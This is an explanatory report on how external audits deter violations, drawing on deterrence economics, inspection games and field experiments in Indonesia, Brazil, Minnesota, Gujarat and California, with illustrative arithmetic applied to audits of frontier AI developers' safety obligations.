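# What external audits can deter: detection, sanctions and the safety obligations of AI developers

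## How an audit deters a violation

In an external audit, people outside an organisation examine whether it meets its obligations. They may work for a public authority, as tax inspectors do, or for a private body. An audit by a private body that is neither the organisation itself nor the regulator is called a third-party audit, and the organisation often chooses and pays the auditor. Tax offices, environmental agencies and buyers of factory goods have relied on external audits for decades. Lawmakers and companies have begun to extend them to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold).

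One purpose of an audit is deterrence. A company that could profit by breaking a rule complies because it expects to lose more from detection than it would gain. When deterrence works, the auditor finds no violation. Audits also catch honest mistakes. A bookkeeper who entered a figure in the wrong column is usually glad to be told, so no penalty is needed. Finally, audits reassure outsiders. A bank is more willing to lend against accounts that someone else has checked, even if the borrower never considered cheating. Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at another. A friendly annual review, for example, may correct dozens of mistakes without deterring deliberate violations.

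An audit can deter a violation only when the firm is choosing whether to comply. A firm that does not know a rule applies to it never weighs the penalty against the gain, and a threat does not help a firm that lacks the staff, instruments or know-how to comply. A large penalty can still reduce ignorance, because it gives firms a reason to hire someone who reads the rules, and because some ignorance is deliberate. But if nobody yet knows how to run a required test, no fine will produce the test by the day it is due. Audits also have nothing to deter among those who would comply anyway. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) distinguishes "habitual compliers", who try to report their income correctly whatever the odds of an audit, from strategic taxpayers, who weigh the gain from cheating against the risk and are the only ones an audit can deter.

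### Four classes of obligation

Much also depends on what the rule demands, because some failures are far easier to see than others. Obligations fall into four classes:

- A disclosure duty is an obligation to publish or file something by a set date. Companies must file annual accounts. An AI developer may have to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models.
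- A procedure duty is an obligation to carry out a stated step, such as a test, a review or a log entry. A restaurant kitchen writes down the temperature of its refrigerators every day; an AI developer might have to run a named set of tests before each release.
- A result duty is an obligation to keep a measurable quantity within a limit. A factory chimney may emit only so much soot per hour. A comparable rule for AI might cap the share of a fixed list of questions about weapons that a model answers.
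- An adequacy duty is an obligation to do something well enough, where only expert judgement can settle whether the effort sufficed. A surgeon must operate with reasonable care. An AI developer might have to test a model well enough to support its claim that the model is safe to release.

One activity can fall under all four. A law could require a developer to run a set of tests, keep the model's score below a set limit, publish the results by June, and make the tests good enough to reveal a dangerous model. An auditor can easily check the publication date online, but two competent experts may still disagree about the quality of the tests after a month's work.

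### The economic model of a violation

The standard theory of deterrence comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated the offender as an ordinary person making an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if the expected utility (the satisfaction from each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as much as robbery. In symbols, the expected utility of an offence is

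p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, F the punishment in money terms, and U the utility that the person draws from a given sum. For someone indifferent to risk, this comes down to Y − p × F. Only the product of probability and punishment matters, and a 10% chance of losing $1 million deters exactly as much as a 1% chance of losing $10 million. People who dislike risk respond more to a rise in the punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the probability. Those who enjoy risk respond more to the probability.

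Becker wrote that if deterrence were the only aim, the state could raise the probability of conviction close to 1 and set the punishment above the gain. But catching offenders costs money, while a fine costs society almost nothing because one party receives what the other loses. If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is therefore an enormous fine with a tiny probability of conviction. Graetz and colleagues repeat a joke that describes this policy as "hanging with probability zero". Becker saw one obstacle to it, that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict.

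Allingham and Sandmo applied the model to income tax in 1972, and Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, later restated it. A taxpayer decides how much income to conceal. Each concealed dollar saves the tax rate t if nobody discovers it. On discovery, the taxpayer pays a penalty rate θ on that dollar instead of t. Concealing some income pays whenever

t > p × θ

so if the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, a calculating taxpayer cheats as long as the chance of discovery is below one half. Realistic audit frequencies lie well below one in ten. Read literally, the model predicts that nearly everybody evades tax, and critics have taken this as a sign that something is missing from it.

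Sandmo offers several corrections. Taxpayers act on what they believe is the probability of being caught, which may be much higher than the true one. Being caught can bring social stigma as well as a fine. Some people have a conscience, which makes evasion less attractive even when there will be no audit. And employers in most Western countries report wages directly to the tax office, so employees who understate their wages are almost certain to be caught even without an audit.

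The simple model treats the probability of an audit and the probability of detection as the same. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2009) note in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* that detection through an audit is usually less likely than the audit itself, because auditors may miss hidden income. Where a tax office can match a return against reports from employers and banks, detection can instead be far more likely than an audit. They conclude from audits of Danish taxpayers that most people comply because they are unable to cheat successfully, rather than unwilling to try. They also let the chance of detection grow with the size of the evasion, which makes the model's prediction less gloomy. Suppose the penalty equals the tax evaded. If the chance of detection is the same for every amount, it must reach one half before cheating stops paying. If it rises in proportion to the amount concealed,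 the taxpayer stops concealing more once it reaches one quarter.

Sandmo also warns that the model equates discovery with conviction, although a court may not uphold the tax office's assessment.

### The deterrence condition

Becker's single probability covers several steps, any of which can fail. An auditor has to come, notice the violation, and report it to someone who can act on it, and that person or body has to punish it. The table gives each step a symbol, with two examples. All the numbers in the table and the arithmetic below are invented.

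| Symbol | Meaning | Skimped safety testing | Missed filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Audit probability: the chance that a given organisation faces an audit in a given period | 1 | 1 |
| d | Detection rate: the chance that the auditor finds a violation that exists | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| f | False-finding rate: the chance that the auditor sees a violation where there is none | 0 | 0 |
| r | Chance that the auditor reports a finding | 0.5 | 0.9 |
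| s | Chance that a report leads to a penalty | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| F | Penalty | $100M | $3M |
| L | Loss from publicity once a report is out | 0 | 0 |
| G | Gain from violating | $5M | $0.2M |
| | Expected penalty | $3M | about $1.3M |

A firm that violates expects to lose a × d × r × (s × F + L). The penalty F arrives only if somebody imposes it, hence the factor s; the loss from publicity L follows from the report alone. A firm that complies also expects to lose something if auditors make mistakes, namely a × f × r × (s × F + L). Compliance saves the difference between these two sums, and the violation does not pay if that difference exceeds the gain:

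a × r × (d − f) × (s × F + L) > G

Suppose a firm can save $5 million by skimping on safety testing. An auditor comes every year and has a 20% chance of noticing the problem. If she notices it, she has a 50% chance of reporting it, and a report has a 30% chance of leading to a $100 million fine. The expected penalty is therefore $3 million (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × $100 million), which is less than the firm saves, so it skimps. More audits would not help, because the probability of an audit, a, is already 1. A larger fine would deter the firm only if it exceeded about $167 million. If better methods raised the detection rate to 40%, the expected penalty would double to $6 million and the firm would test properly.

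An auditor may also find violations that never happened. If her false-finding rate is 0.15, a firm that skimps still expects to lose $6 million, but a firm that tests properly now expects to lose $2.25 million. Complying therefore saves only $3.75 million in expected penalties, which is less than it costs, so the firm goes back to skimping. If compliant firms were as likely to be found in violation as firms that skimp, the audit would deter nothing, however large the fine. Graetz and colleagues assume in their basic model that truthful taxpayers never pay a fine. That is reasonable where a bank statement settles the matter, but it is a much stronger assumption for a duty that depends on expert judgement. There an auditor can raise her detection rate, d, simply by calling more things inadequate, but this also raises her false-finding rate, f. In the example, moving from d = 0.2 and f = 0 to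 d = 0.4 and f = 0.15 doubles both the share of violations she catches and the expected penalty for skimping, but the expected loss that a firm avoids by complying rises by only a quarter, from $3 million to $3.75 million.

An audit does deter the missed filing, although the maximum fine is only $3 million. A missing document is hard to overlook and hard to dispute, so the auditor nearly always finds and reports it. The expected penalty is about $1.3 million, more than six times the $200,000 that the firm saves by not filing. If the regulator audited only one firm in six, the expected penalty would still slightly exceed that saving. A $3 million fine deters this violation while a $100 million fine fails to deter the other, so one can tell little about deterrence from the fine in a statute without knowing which violation it applies to.

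Because the condition is a product, if any link is zero, the others have no effect. A violation is sanctionable only if someone has the evidence, the legal power and the will to punish it. If any of these is missing, s is zero, however good the auditor is. Publicity can still have some deterrent effect in that case. In the testing example, a dollar lost through publicity deters more than three times as much as a dollar of fines, because the loss doesn't depend on a regulator acting. With everything else unchanged, a publicity loss of just over $20 million would make the original firm comply.

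The condition compares averages, so it describes a risk-neutral firm. By Becker's argument, a firm that fears a rare catastrophic fine needs less deterrence than the formula implies. Compliance also depends on what managers believe each term to be. If they overestimate the auditor's ability to detect violations, they comply for longer than the true figures warrant, and they stop too early once they have seen the auditor miss something.

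### What the violator can pay

A penalty deters only up to what the violator owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with assets of $30,000, who would treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000 because he would lose everything either way. Its corporate example is an electric utility with assets of only $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Most of that loss would fall on others, so the utility may build a plant it ought not to build, and then spend too little on its safety. In the paper's model of strict liability, where whoever causes harm must pay for it, injurers with more assets take more care, and those with few enough assets take none.

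In the testing example, the better auditor had a detection rate of 0.4 and no false findings. With that auditor, a $100 million fine produced an expected penalty of $6 million, which was enough to deter the firm from skimping. If the firm can pay only $60 million before it goes bankrupt, the expected penalty falls to $3.6 million and the firm skimps, even if the statute sets a higher fine. Becker's cheap policy of rare audits and very large fines has the same limit, because the fine needed to make up for a small probability of being caught soon exceeds the violator's wealth.

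Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, under which someone who takes proper care owes nothing if an accident follows. Because proper care eliminates liability rather than just making it less likely, even some injurers who could not pay for all the harm they might cause take the efficient amount of care. An accurate audit is similar because a firm that complies has nothing to fear from it. False findings of violations weaken that protection. Insurance does not reliably restore the incentive to take care. Shavell shows that coverage may weaken it when the insurer cannot observe how careful its client is.

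### Why an inspector would inspect

So far the audit probability has been fixed. But inspectors have budgets and respond to what they expect to find. Graetz and colleagues criticize the models that followed Becker for leaving the enforcer out. The alternative is a class of models called inspection games. According to Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir's *Inspection games* (2002), these grew out of the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and spread to auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance.

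Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out the simplest version. The citizen (here, the firm) gains from an undetected violation, loses on balance from a detected one, and gets nothing for compliance. The inspector pays a cost for every inspection and earns a reward, larger than the cost, for each violation she catches. If all firms comply, inspecting is a waste of money and she stops. Once she stops, violating pays. Once firms violate, inspecting pays again. No fixed pair of choices is stable, and the only equilibrium (a state in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone) is one in which both sides act at random with certain probabilities:

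- firms violate with a probability equal to the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward;
- the inspector inspects with a probability equal to the gain from violating divided by the penalty.

In this model, the penalty does not affect how often firms violate. Suppose an inspection costs 1 and catching a violation earns the inspector 10, while a violation gains the firm 5 and the penalty is 100. Firms then violate 10% of the time, and the inspector visits 5% of the time. If the legislature doubles the penalty to 200, the inspector halves her visits to 2.5%, which saves money on inspections, but firms still violate 10% of the time.

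How seriously to take this paradox depends on the inspector's incentives. In the model by Graetz and colleagues, the tax office wants revenue and keeps the fines. It audits only if the share of false returns among those reporting a low income exceeds a trigger level. That level is the cost of an audit divided by the sum of the extra tax and fine that a successful audit brings in. With an audit cost of $1,000, extra tax of $4,000 and a fine of $1,000, the trigger is 20%. Raising the fine to $6,000 lowers it to 10%, so a higher penalty does reduce violations here, because it gives the tax office more reason to audit. An inspector on a fixed salary, or a private auditor paid by the firm, has no such stake in the fine. The same model has another equilibrium, in which the tax office never audits and every strategic taxpayer with income to conceal conceals it. This occurs if audits cost enough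 or strategic taxpayers are few enough.

Ishikawa and Fontanari propose a different resolution of the paradox. They simulate finite populations in which citizens and inspectors copy more successful peers, and find that chance fluctuations combined with high penalties tend to eliminate violations. Penalties barely above the gain from a violation also work, and intermediate ones work worst. But when inspectors are very scarce compared with citizens, the size of the penalty again makes no difference. The result depends on imitation within sizeable populations, which is a doubtful description of an industry with a handful of large companies.

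A stronger remedy is for the inspector to announce her strategy in advance and bind herself to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. Graetz and colleagues point out that once the tax returns are in, the tax office would rather not carry out the audits it announced, and taxpayers who foresee this ignore the announcement. A statute that requires an audit every year makes the threat credible because the inspector no longer decides whether to audit. But the statute guarantees only that the audit takes place. An auditor who expects to find nothing can still examine very little, in which case a stays at 1 and the game continues through the auditor's choice of effort, which affects d.

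Commitment also deters violations for only a limited time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover and an inspectee who can count the visits. With one inspection for two periods and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the paper's formula gives a one-third probability of inspecting in the first period; otherwise the inspector waits. If the inspector can commit to such a random schedule, the inspectee acts legally while an inspection remains, but nothing in the model deters a violation after the last one.

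## What happens to compliance when audits become more likely

By the deterrence condition, more frequent audits should reduce violations unless another link is zero. This is hard to test because regulators usually send auditors where they expect trouble. The most audited firms are therefore often the worst offenders, and a naive comparison would suggest that audits cause violations. Choosing by lottery which firms face more audits solves this problem. Auditors who visit more often also find more violations, even if the true number is falling, so the best experiments measure violations without relying on the auditors.

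### From a 4% risk to certainty

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with money from a national programme financed by a World Bank loan. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the sand, rocks and gravel, hired workers and laid the surface. The team could steal by agreeing with suppliers to bill for more gravel than arrived, or by charging the project wages for neighbours who had worked unpaid.

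The government's development audit agency normally audited about 4% of these projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that the agency would certainly audit their project. The auditors would check the accounts, inspect the road and read out their findings at an open village meeting. To show that the threat was real, they visited one village in each selected subdistrict during construction.

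Olken measured theft separately. After construction, engineers surveyed each road without notice to the villagers, digging ten holes at random points and measuring the materials in them. The survey team also asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken used these data to estimate what each road had cost and compared the estimate with what the village had reported. Since some sand and gravel disappears on any building site, he also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

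In villages with the ordinary audit risk, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were certain of an audit. The difference is about 8 percentage points, or roughly 30% of the level in the ordinary-risk villages. When the culverts and retaining walls beside the roads are included, the reduction is about 9 points in every version of the analysis. For the roads alone, it falls to 4.8 points and is no longer statistically significant when Olken compares villages only within the groups from which he drew the lottery. That version effectively drops 13 of the 50 groups, because in each of them either all the remaining villages were due for an audit or none were.

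The reduction in theft seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from any correction by the auditors. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction had no less money missing than villages still waiting for a visit. Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. After allowing for taxes, villagers' time and the longer life of the roads, Olken estimates the net benefit at about $250 per village.

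Asking villagers to do the monitoring worked less well. In some villages Olken distributed hundreds of invitations, sometimes with anonymous comment forms, to the meetings where the building team accounted for the money. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but missing spending fell by at most 3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The invitations did reduce the theft of wages, apparently because workers came to claim their own pay, while no individual stood to gain from complaining about missing gravel. Comment forms reduced theft only when schools handed them out. Neighbourhood heads seem to have given them to villagers who already liked the project.

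### Why almost a fifth stayed missing

The audit probability rose 25-fold, yet almost 20% of the money remained unaccounted for. This level depends on the estimate of normal losses, so it is less certain than the difference between the two groups. The explanation lies in the steps between an audit and a sanction. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages. Where they rated a village's administration one standard deviation better, the engineers found 5.5 percentage points less money missing, so the auditors were neither incompetent nor entirely corrupt.

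Most of these problems were procedural, however. In half of the villages the daily expense ledger did not follow the rules, in 38% the team had not sought bids properly, and in 17% some receipts were missing. In one village the auditors could not verify the purchase of 300 sacks of cement because there was no receipt, which is suspicious but doesn't prove theft. Olken concludes that few findings, if any, would have supported a prosecution. In terms of the deterrence condition, the detection rate was high for bad bookkeeping and much lower for provable theft, and the chance of a criminal penalty was close to zero.

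Village officials still had reason to fear embarrassment, and village heads could lose an election. Where the head faced an election within two years, audits reduced missing spending to about 6% (a point estimate). Olken takes this as a sign that audits work better when exposure would do officials more harm. The lottery did not assign election dates, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main one, but its result is consistent with the deterrence condition.

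Officials may also have found another way to profit, by giving project jobs to relatives. The auditors examined the accounts and the road but did not check who had got the jobs. Audits made relatives of village officials 8 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the project, and relatives of the project head 14 points more likely, when the average for all households was 30%. If relatives were hired because they were more reliable workers, audits should also have helped villagers with many social ties, who should be reliable for the same reason, but audits did not significantly raise their chances of a job. Olken considers the evidence for nepotism suggestive rather than conclusive.

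### The same audit risk for different offences

In an experiment in Brazil, the same auditors examined several kinds of misconduct on one visit, which allows a comparison between them that the study of Indonesian roads does not. Zamboni and Litschig, who report the experiment in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2011), designed it with the federal audit agency, which already chose municipalities for audit by lottery. In May 2009 the agency drew 120 municipalities and announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later. For that year, the 120 municipalities faced an audit risk of 25%, compared with about 5% for others.

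| What the auditors checked | Share with irregularities at ordinary audit risk | Effect of higher audit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | down about 15 points |
| Households that health workers visited less than once a month, as required | about 50% | no detectable change |
| Households that could not see a doctor when they needed one | 22% | no detectable change |
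| Households whose cash benefit was wrong for their income | 14% | no detectable change |

The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchases fell too, by about 10 percentage points from 18%. Most of the improvement came from purchases where officials could restrict who bid. Auctions open to every supplier had less corruption to begin with and changed little.

Zamboni and Litschig explain the pattern by what an audit adds to the chance of punishment. Their theoretical model, in Zamboni and Litschig's online appendix (2018), comes down to

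p = q₀ + a × (q₁ − q₀)

where p is the overall chance of a sanction, a the audit probability, q₁ the chance of a sanction if there is an audit, and q₀ the chance if there is none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit leads to punishment 30% of the time and that nobody is punished without one. Raising a from 5% to 25% then raises p from 1.5% to 7.5%. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, more audits change nothing.

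In purchasing, the gap between q₁ and q₀ was probably large. Officials have to document every step, so an audit produces evidence that a court can use, and the penalties include prison. In health care, an audit added little. Patients might tell an auditor that the clinic was often closed, but the staff could deny it and faced dismissal at worst. With cash benefits, q₀ was probably already high, since neighbours and local administrators can see how many children a family has and roughly what it earns. Audits may therefore have no effect either because the violation is hard to punish even after an audit, or because it is easy to detect without one.

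This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not vary the sanctions or the quality of the evidence. The health estimates are also imprecise. For the missed monthly visits, the data are compatible with an improvement or a deterioration of 21 percentage points.

A more basic weakness of the purchasing result is that the federal auditors measured the corruption themselves, so officials who expected them may have become better at hiding it. Zamboni and Litschig reply that an official can hardly hide the choice of an illegally restrictive bidding procedure, and this offence became rarer too. They could not rule out that corruption moved to money outside the federal audit, such as state grants, although they found no shift in federal transfers or municipal spending. Mayors may also have responded earlier in the process. Ramos (2018), in *Estimating the nature of political corruption*,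 found in a Brazilian policy experiment that mayors requested less money for infrastructure when audits became more likely.

The Brazilian results also suggest that audits can deter corruption without being certain. When the risk of an audit was 25%, corruption in purchasing fell by about half, a larger proportional drop than certain audits produced in Indonesia. The two measures differ too much for a precise comparison, and Brazilian officials had more to fear if auditors found corruption. Still, Olken suspects that a probability of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the effect at a fraction of the cost.

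### Taxpayers with something to hide

The opportunity to cheat also mattered in Minnesota. In January 1995, the state tax department wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers before they filed. It told them that it would examine their next state and federal returns, and might go back to earlier years if it found irregularities. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compares the change in their taxes since the previous year with the change among similar taxpayers who received no letter.

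Taxpayers with incomes up to $100,000, who make up 97% of the population, paid $87 more on average, an increase of about 6%. The department had oversampled people with business income. Adjusted for this, the increase was $41, which is not statistically significant. The balance that taxpayers still owed when they filed gave a more precise estimate of $51. Receiving a letter was probably not the cause, because the department also wrote to 3,448 comparable taxpayers to offer extra help, and they did not report more income or pay more tax.

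The response came mostly from people with the opportunity to evade. Taxpayers with business or farm income who also paid estimated tax (instalments on income from which no employer withholds tax) paid $186 more, an increase of almost 10%. The others paid $36 more, and the published study, *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, found no statistically significant effect on people without such income. Kleven and colleagues likewise found in Denmark that most people comply because they are unable to cheat.

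High earners reacted differently. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) found that the reported income of high earners who got the letter "fell sharply" relative to the control group. According to The New Republic, even high earners with little opportunity to evade reported 17% less tax. In Coleman's more cautious account of the same trial, high earners who got the letter paid $288 less on average, but the standard error was $2,482, so this average is almost uninformative. A test that ignores the size of extreme changes did find a modest decline. However, 21% of the high earners with a letter declared additional items of income, compared with 13% of the control group, so some became more forthcoming. The direction of the overall effect is therefore better established than its size.

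Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that wealthy taxpayers see an audit as a negotiation. As Tax Notes describes the idea, sophisticated taxpayers or their advisers treat the original return as the starting point for a compromise. If they know an auditor is coming, they have a reason to report less on that return. The deterrence condition leaves this out, because it assumes that the auditor either finds a violation or does not. The idea makes most sense where the rules are open to interpretation, and a taxpayer who can afford a good adviser has more room to argue than one whose whole income is a salary.

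### When extra inspections change little

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on an experiment with 960 industrial plants. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at plants chosen by lottery, but compliance rose only slightly. The inspectors were public officials, unlike the private auditors whom some of the same economists studied in another Gujarat experiment.

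The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates on those it suspects of heavy pollution. Half of the plants receive less than one visit a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. Random visits turned up fewer extreme polluters, and the regulator uses its costly sanctions, such as ordering a plant to close, mainly against those polluters. A plant slightly over the limit could therefore expect more visits but not much more punishment. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection targeted by the regulator reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experimental data, so it depends on the model's assumptions about how plants and the regulator behave.

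Inspection games support random inspections because firms cannot predict them, but a purely random schedule makes no use of what the inspector knows about which firms are likely to be in violation. Inspectors can use that knowledge and remain unpredictable by giving every firm some chance of a visit and suspicious firms a higher one.

Random safety inspections reduced workplace injuries in California. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety regulator inspected at random with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The study detected no loss of jobs or sales at the inspected firms and no increase in closures.

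It is less clear how much of this was deterrence. Both groups had faced the same chance of an inspection beforehand, so the comparison measures the effect of a visit but not the effect of the threat. A visit can make managers fear the next one, but it can also show them an unguarded saw they had never noticed, which they may then repair without any thought of a fine. Workers benefit from fewer injuries in either case, but only the fear of another inspection would work against a firm that knows about the hazard and prefers not to pay for the repair.

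### How long the effect lasts and whether it spreads

The threat of an audit can have a general deterrent effect, while being audited may make taxpayers either more or less compliant in later years (Erard, Kirchler and Olsen, 2021, *The Specific Deterrence Implications of Increased Reliance on Correspondence Audits*).

In the United Kingdom, being audited led taxpayers to report more tax for at least five years afterwards. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) found this in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, which studied a programme of random audits covering more than 53,000 tax returns. Only taxpayers whose returns contained errors that the auditors had found changed their behaviour, and this later change brought in 60 to 65% of all the revenue from the audits. The effect lasted longer for stable sources of income. Advani and colleagues explain this by what the tax office learns from an audit.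 Once an auditor has found a pension, its owner can hardly leave it out the next year, whereas a small business's profit in one year is a poor guide to its profit in the next. On this account, the threat of an audit alone could not have had the same effect, because sending a taxpayer a warning letter tells the tax office nothing new about their income.

An audit that misses violations can lower compliance afterwards. In a laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, varied how much undeclared income an audit uncovered. Compliance rose after effective audits and fell after ineffective ones, presumably because participants learned from the latter how little the auditor could detect. Laboratory subjects play for small sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real taxpayers.

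Effects that depend on an approaching audit fade more quickly. Zamboni and Litschig describe work by Bobonis and colleagues on municipal audits in Puerto Rico, whose dates officials could foresee. Audits just before an election reduced corruption by about 67%, but the difference had disappeared by the next audit. They also cite a study by Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo of an Indian programme in which a non-governmental organisation recorded whether nurses came to work. Absence fell at first, but eighteen months after the start the programme had no effect because administrators had undermined it from within. In another Indian state, a technical system for recording attendance kept working for essentially the whole pilot. Olken, whose audits in Indonesia were a single event, worries that the effects of a permanent programme might fade in a similar way, because villages and auditors would get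 to know each other and bribes might become easier to arrange.

There is little evidence that the threat of audits spreads to the unaudited. Olken expected some spread between neighbouring villages because their officials talk to each other, so he assigned audits to whole subdistricts. This kept spread from distorting the comparison between audited and unaudited villages, but it left no unaudited study villages inside audited subdistricts where he could observe any spread. He found none across subdistrict borders. Unaudited villages close to an audited one had as much money missing as those far away.

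In February 1995, the *St. Paul Pioneer Press* reported that many recipients of the Minnesota letters were upset, and other newspapers picked up the story. Coleman thought that the report, if it had any effect, probably made the threat more credible to people who had received a letter. Taxpayers who hadn't received one could have concluded either that the department was getting stricter or that it was focusing on other people that year.

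## What penalties add, and when they fail

Hardly any of the Indonesian auditors' findings could have supported a prosecution. A finding harms the violator only if the evidence satisfies whoever decides on the penalty, some authority has the legal power to punish and is willing to use it, and the penalty affects the person who made the decision. Criminal courts usually require more proof than regulators who issue administrative fines.

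In the deterrence condition, s, the chance that a report leads to a penalty, depends on both proof and willingness. Suppose the evidence is good enough half of the time, and the regulator acts on good evidence 60% of the time. Then s is 30%, the value in the safety-testing example. An auditor can raise the first figure by documenting her findings better, but she has no influence on the second.

The condition leaves out the last requirement because it treats the firm as a single person. A manager might earn a $200,000 bonus for releasing a product on time and change employers before the regulator fines the company. The shareholders would then pay the fine, and she would keep the bonus. The fine can still influence her if the board foresees it and supervises her accordingly. A penalty on the individual is more direct. In Brazil, for example, a mayor convicted of misconduct in office cannot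 run for any public office for at least five years.

### What an earlier audit changed in Brazil

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) studies the Brazilian audit lotteries that also led to Zamboni and Litschig's experiment. Teams of 10 to 15 federal auditors spent one to two weeks in each selected municipality. Their agency published the reports online and sent them to prosecutors, the federal police and the courts, so the findings reached people who could punish wrongdoing.

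The lottery drew some municipalities more than once, so Avis and colleagues could compare places that had been audited before with places undergoing their first audit. Both groups had faced the same odds of selection. Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the places with an earlier audit, but no detectable difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed forms.

An earlier audit also made a police crackdown on corruption or the conviction of a mayor about 20% more likely, an increase of half a percentage point a year. The increase was concentrated in municipalities that were the seat of a judicial district, where it reached 35%. This fits the idea that audit findings need a nearby court to lead to legal action, although municipalities with courts differ from others in many ways.

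As in Zamboni and Litschig's study, the auditors themselves measured the corruption, so mayors may have learned to hide it. Avis and colleagues found no shift between embezzlement, rigged purchasing and inflated invoices, and no sign that mayors had cleaned up only the sectors that auditors had already examined. These checks make concealment less likely, but they could miss a mayor who had become better at hiding the same kind of fraud.

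The effect also spread to neighbouring municipalities. In municipalities with an AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%, and in those with local television by about 10%. Avis and colleagues found no such effect where there were no local media. Olken had found no spread between Indonesian subdistricts, perhaps because there were few arrests or convictions to hear about.

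### Courts or voters

A mayor who expects an audit may fear prosecutors, voters or both. To separate the two, Avis and colleagues built a model in which a mayor chooses how much effort, e, to put into stealing. Brazilian mayors face a two-term limit, so a second-term mayor in the model has no election left to lose and worries only about legal action. He maximises

e − π × e × (b₀ + b₁ × e)

where π × e is the probability of legal action and b₀ + b₁ × e is its cost, which rises with the amount of stealing. π is higher if the mayor thinks an audit is likely. His best choice is

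e = (1 − b₀ × π) / (2 × b₁ × π)

so he steals less as π rises. A first-term mayor faces the same legal costs and may also lose the next election. The difference between first-term and second-term mayors therefore helps to show how much elections matter. Mayors cannot know how many lotteries the government will hold, so in the model they estimate the risk from their own audits and from those of neighbours they hear about.

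Avis and colleagues then removed each channel in turn to estimate its effect. They estimate that audits reduced corruption by 13.8% through the fear of legal costs and by 5.3% through first-term mayors' fear of voters. Voters' ability to remove the worst mayors contributed less than 0.1%. On these figures, legal costs account for 72% of the reduction and elections for 28%.

The split depends heavily on the model. In a version of the paper from July 2016, five months earlier, Avis and colleagues attributed 94% of the reduction to "non-electoral" costs. "Non-electoral" is also the more accurate label, because mayors may fear disgrace as well as prosecution, and the model cannot distinguish the two. Avis and colleagues also assumed values for b₀ and b₁ instead of estimating them, though they report that other values would mainly rescale the estimated chances of legal action. Direct comparisons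 without the model point the same way but are imprecise. The responses of first-term and second-term mayors to audits did not differ significantly, but the data are also consistent with a sizeable electoral effect. It is reasonable to conclude that legal costs mattered a good deal in Brazil, but not that they account for a particular share of the reduction. In Indonesia, where prosecution was improbable, audits had their largest effect in villages whose heads soon faced an election.

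The paper also simulates heavier punishment, but the result comes from its formula, because no penalty changed during the study. In the simulation, raising the legal cost by 10% reduces corruption by almost 10%, while roughly doubling the audit probability reduces it by 9% to 15%. The formula makes effort inversely proportional to b₁, so a 10% increase in b₁ must cut a second-term mayor's effort by about 9%, whatever happened in Brazil. Testing whether severity deters requires cases in which penalties differed.

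### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews the research on crime and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment. Florida teenagers face much harsher courts when they turn 18, but their offending does not detectably drop then. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. It reduced arrests in this group by about 20%, but probably at a cost well above the benefit.

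More police on the streets, by contrast, consistently reduce crime. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies and other street crimes rose sharply. Fraud changed less, since visible patrols had never done much to deter it. Most corporate violations resemble fraud more than robbery, so adding inspectors to an audit makes detection more certain only if they can see the violation.

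Nagin adds that the evidence is almost all about the probability of apprehension, with little on later steps such as the chance of conviction after an arrest. Nagin also notes that being caught must still have an unpleasant consequence. In an experiment whose result the researchers called "the miracle of the cells", people with unpaid court fines paid them when they faced an imminent and nearly certain jail term, even a short one.

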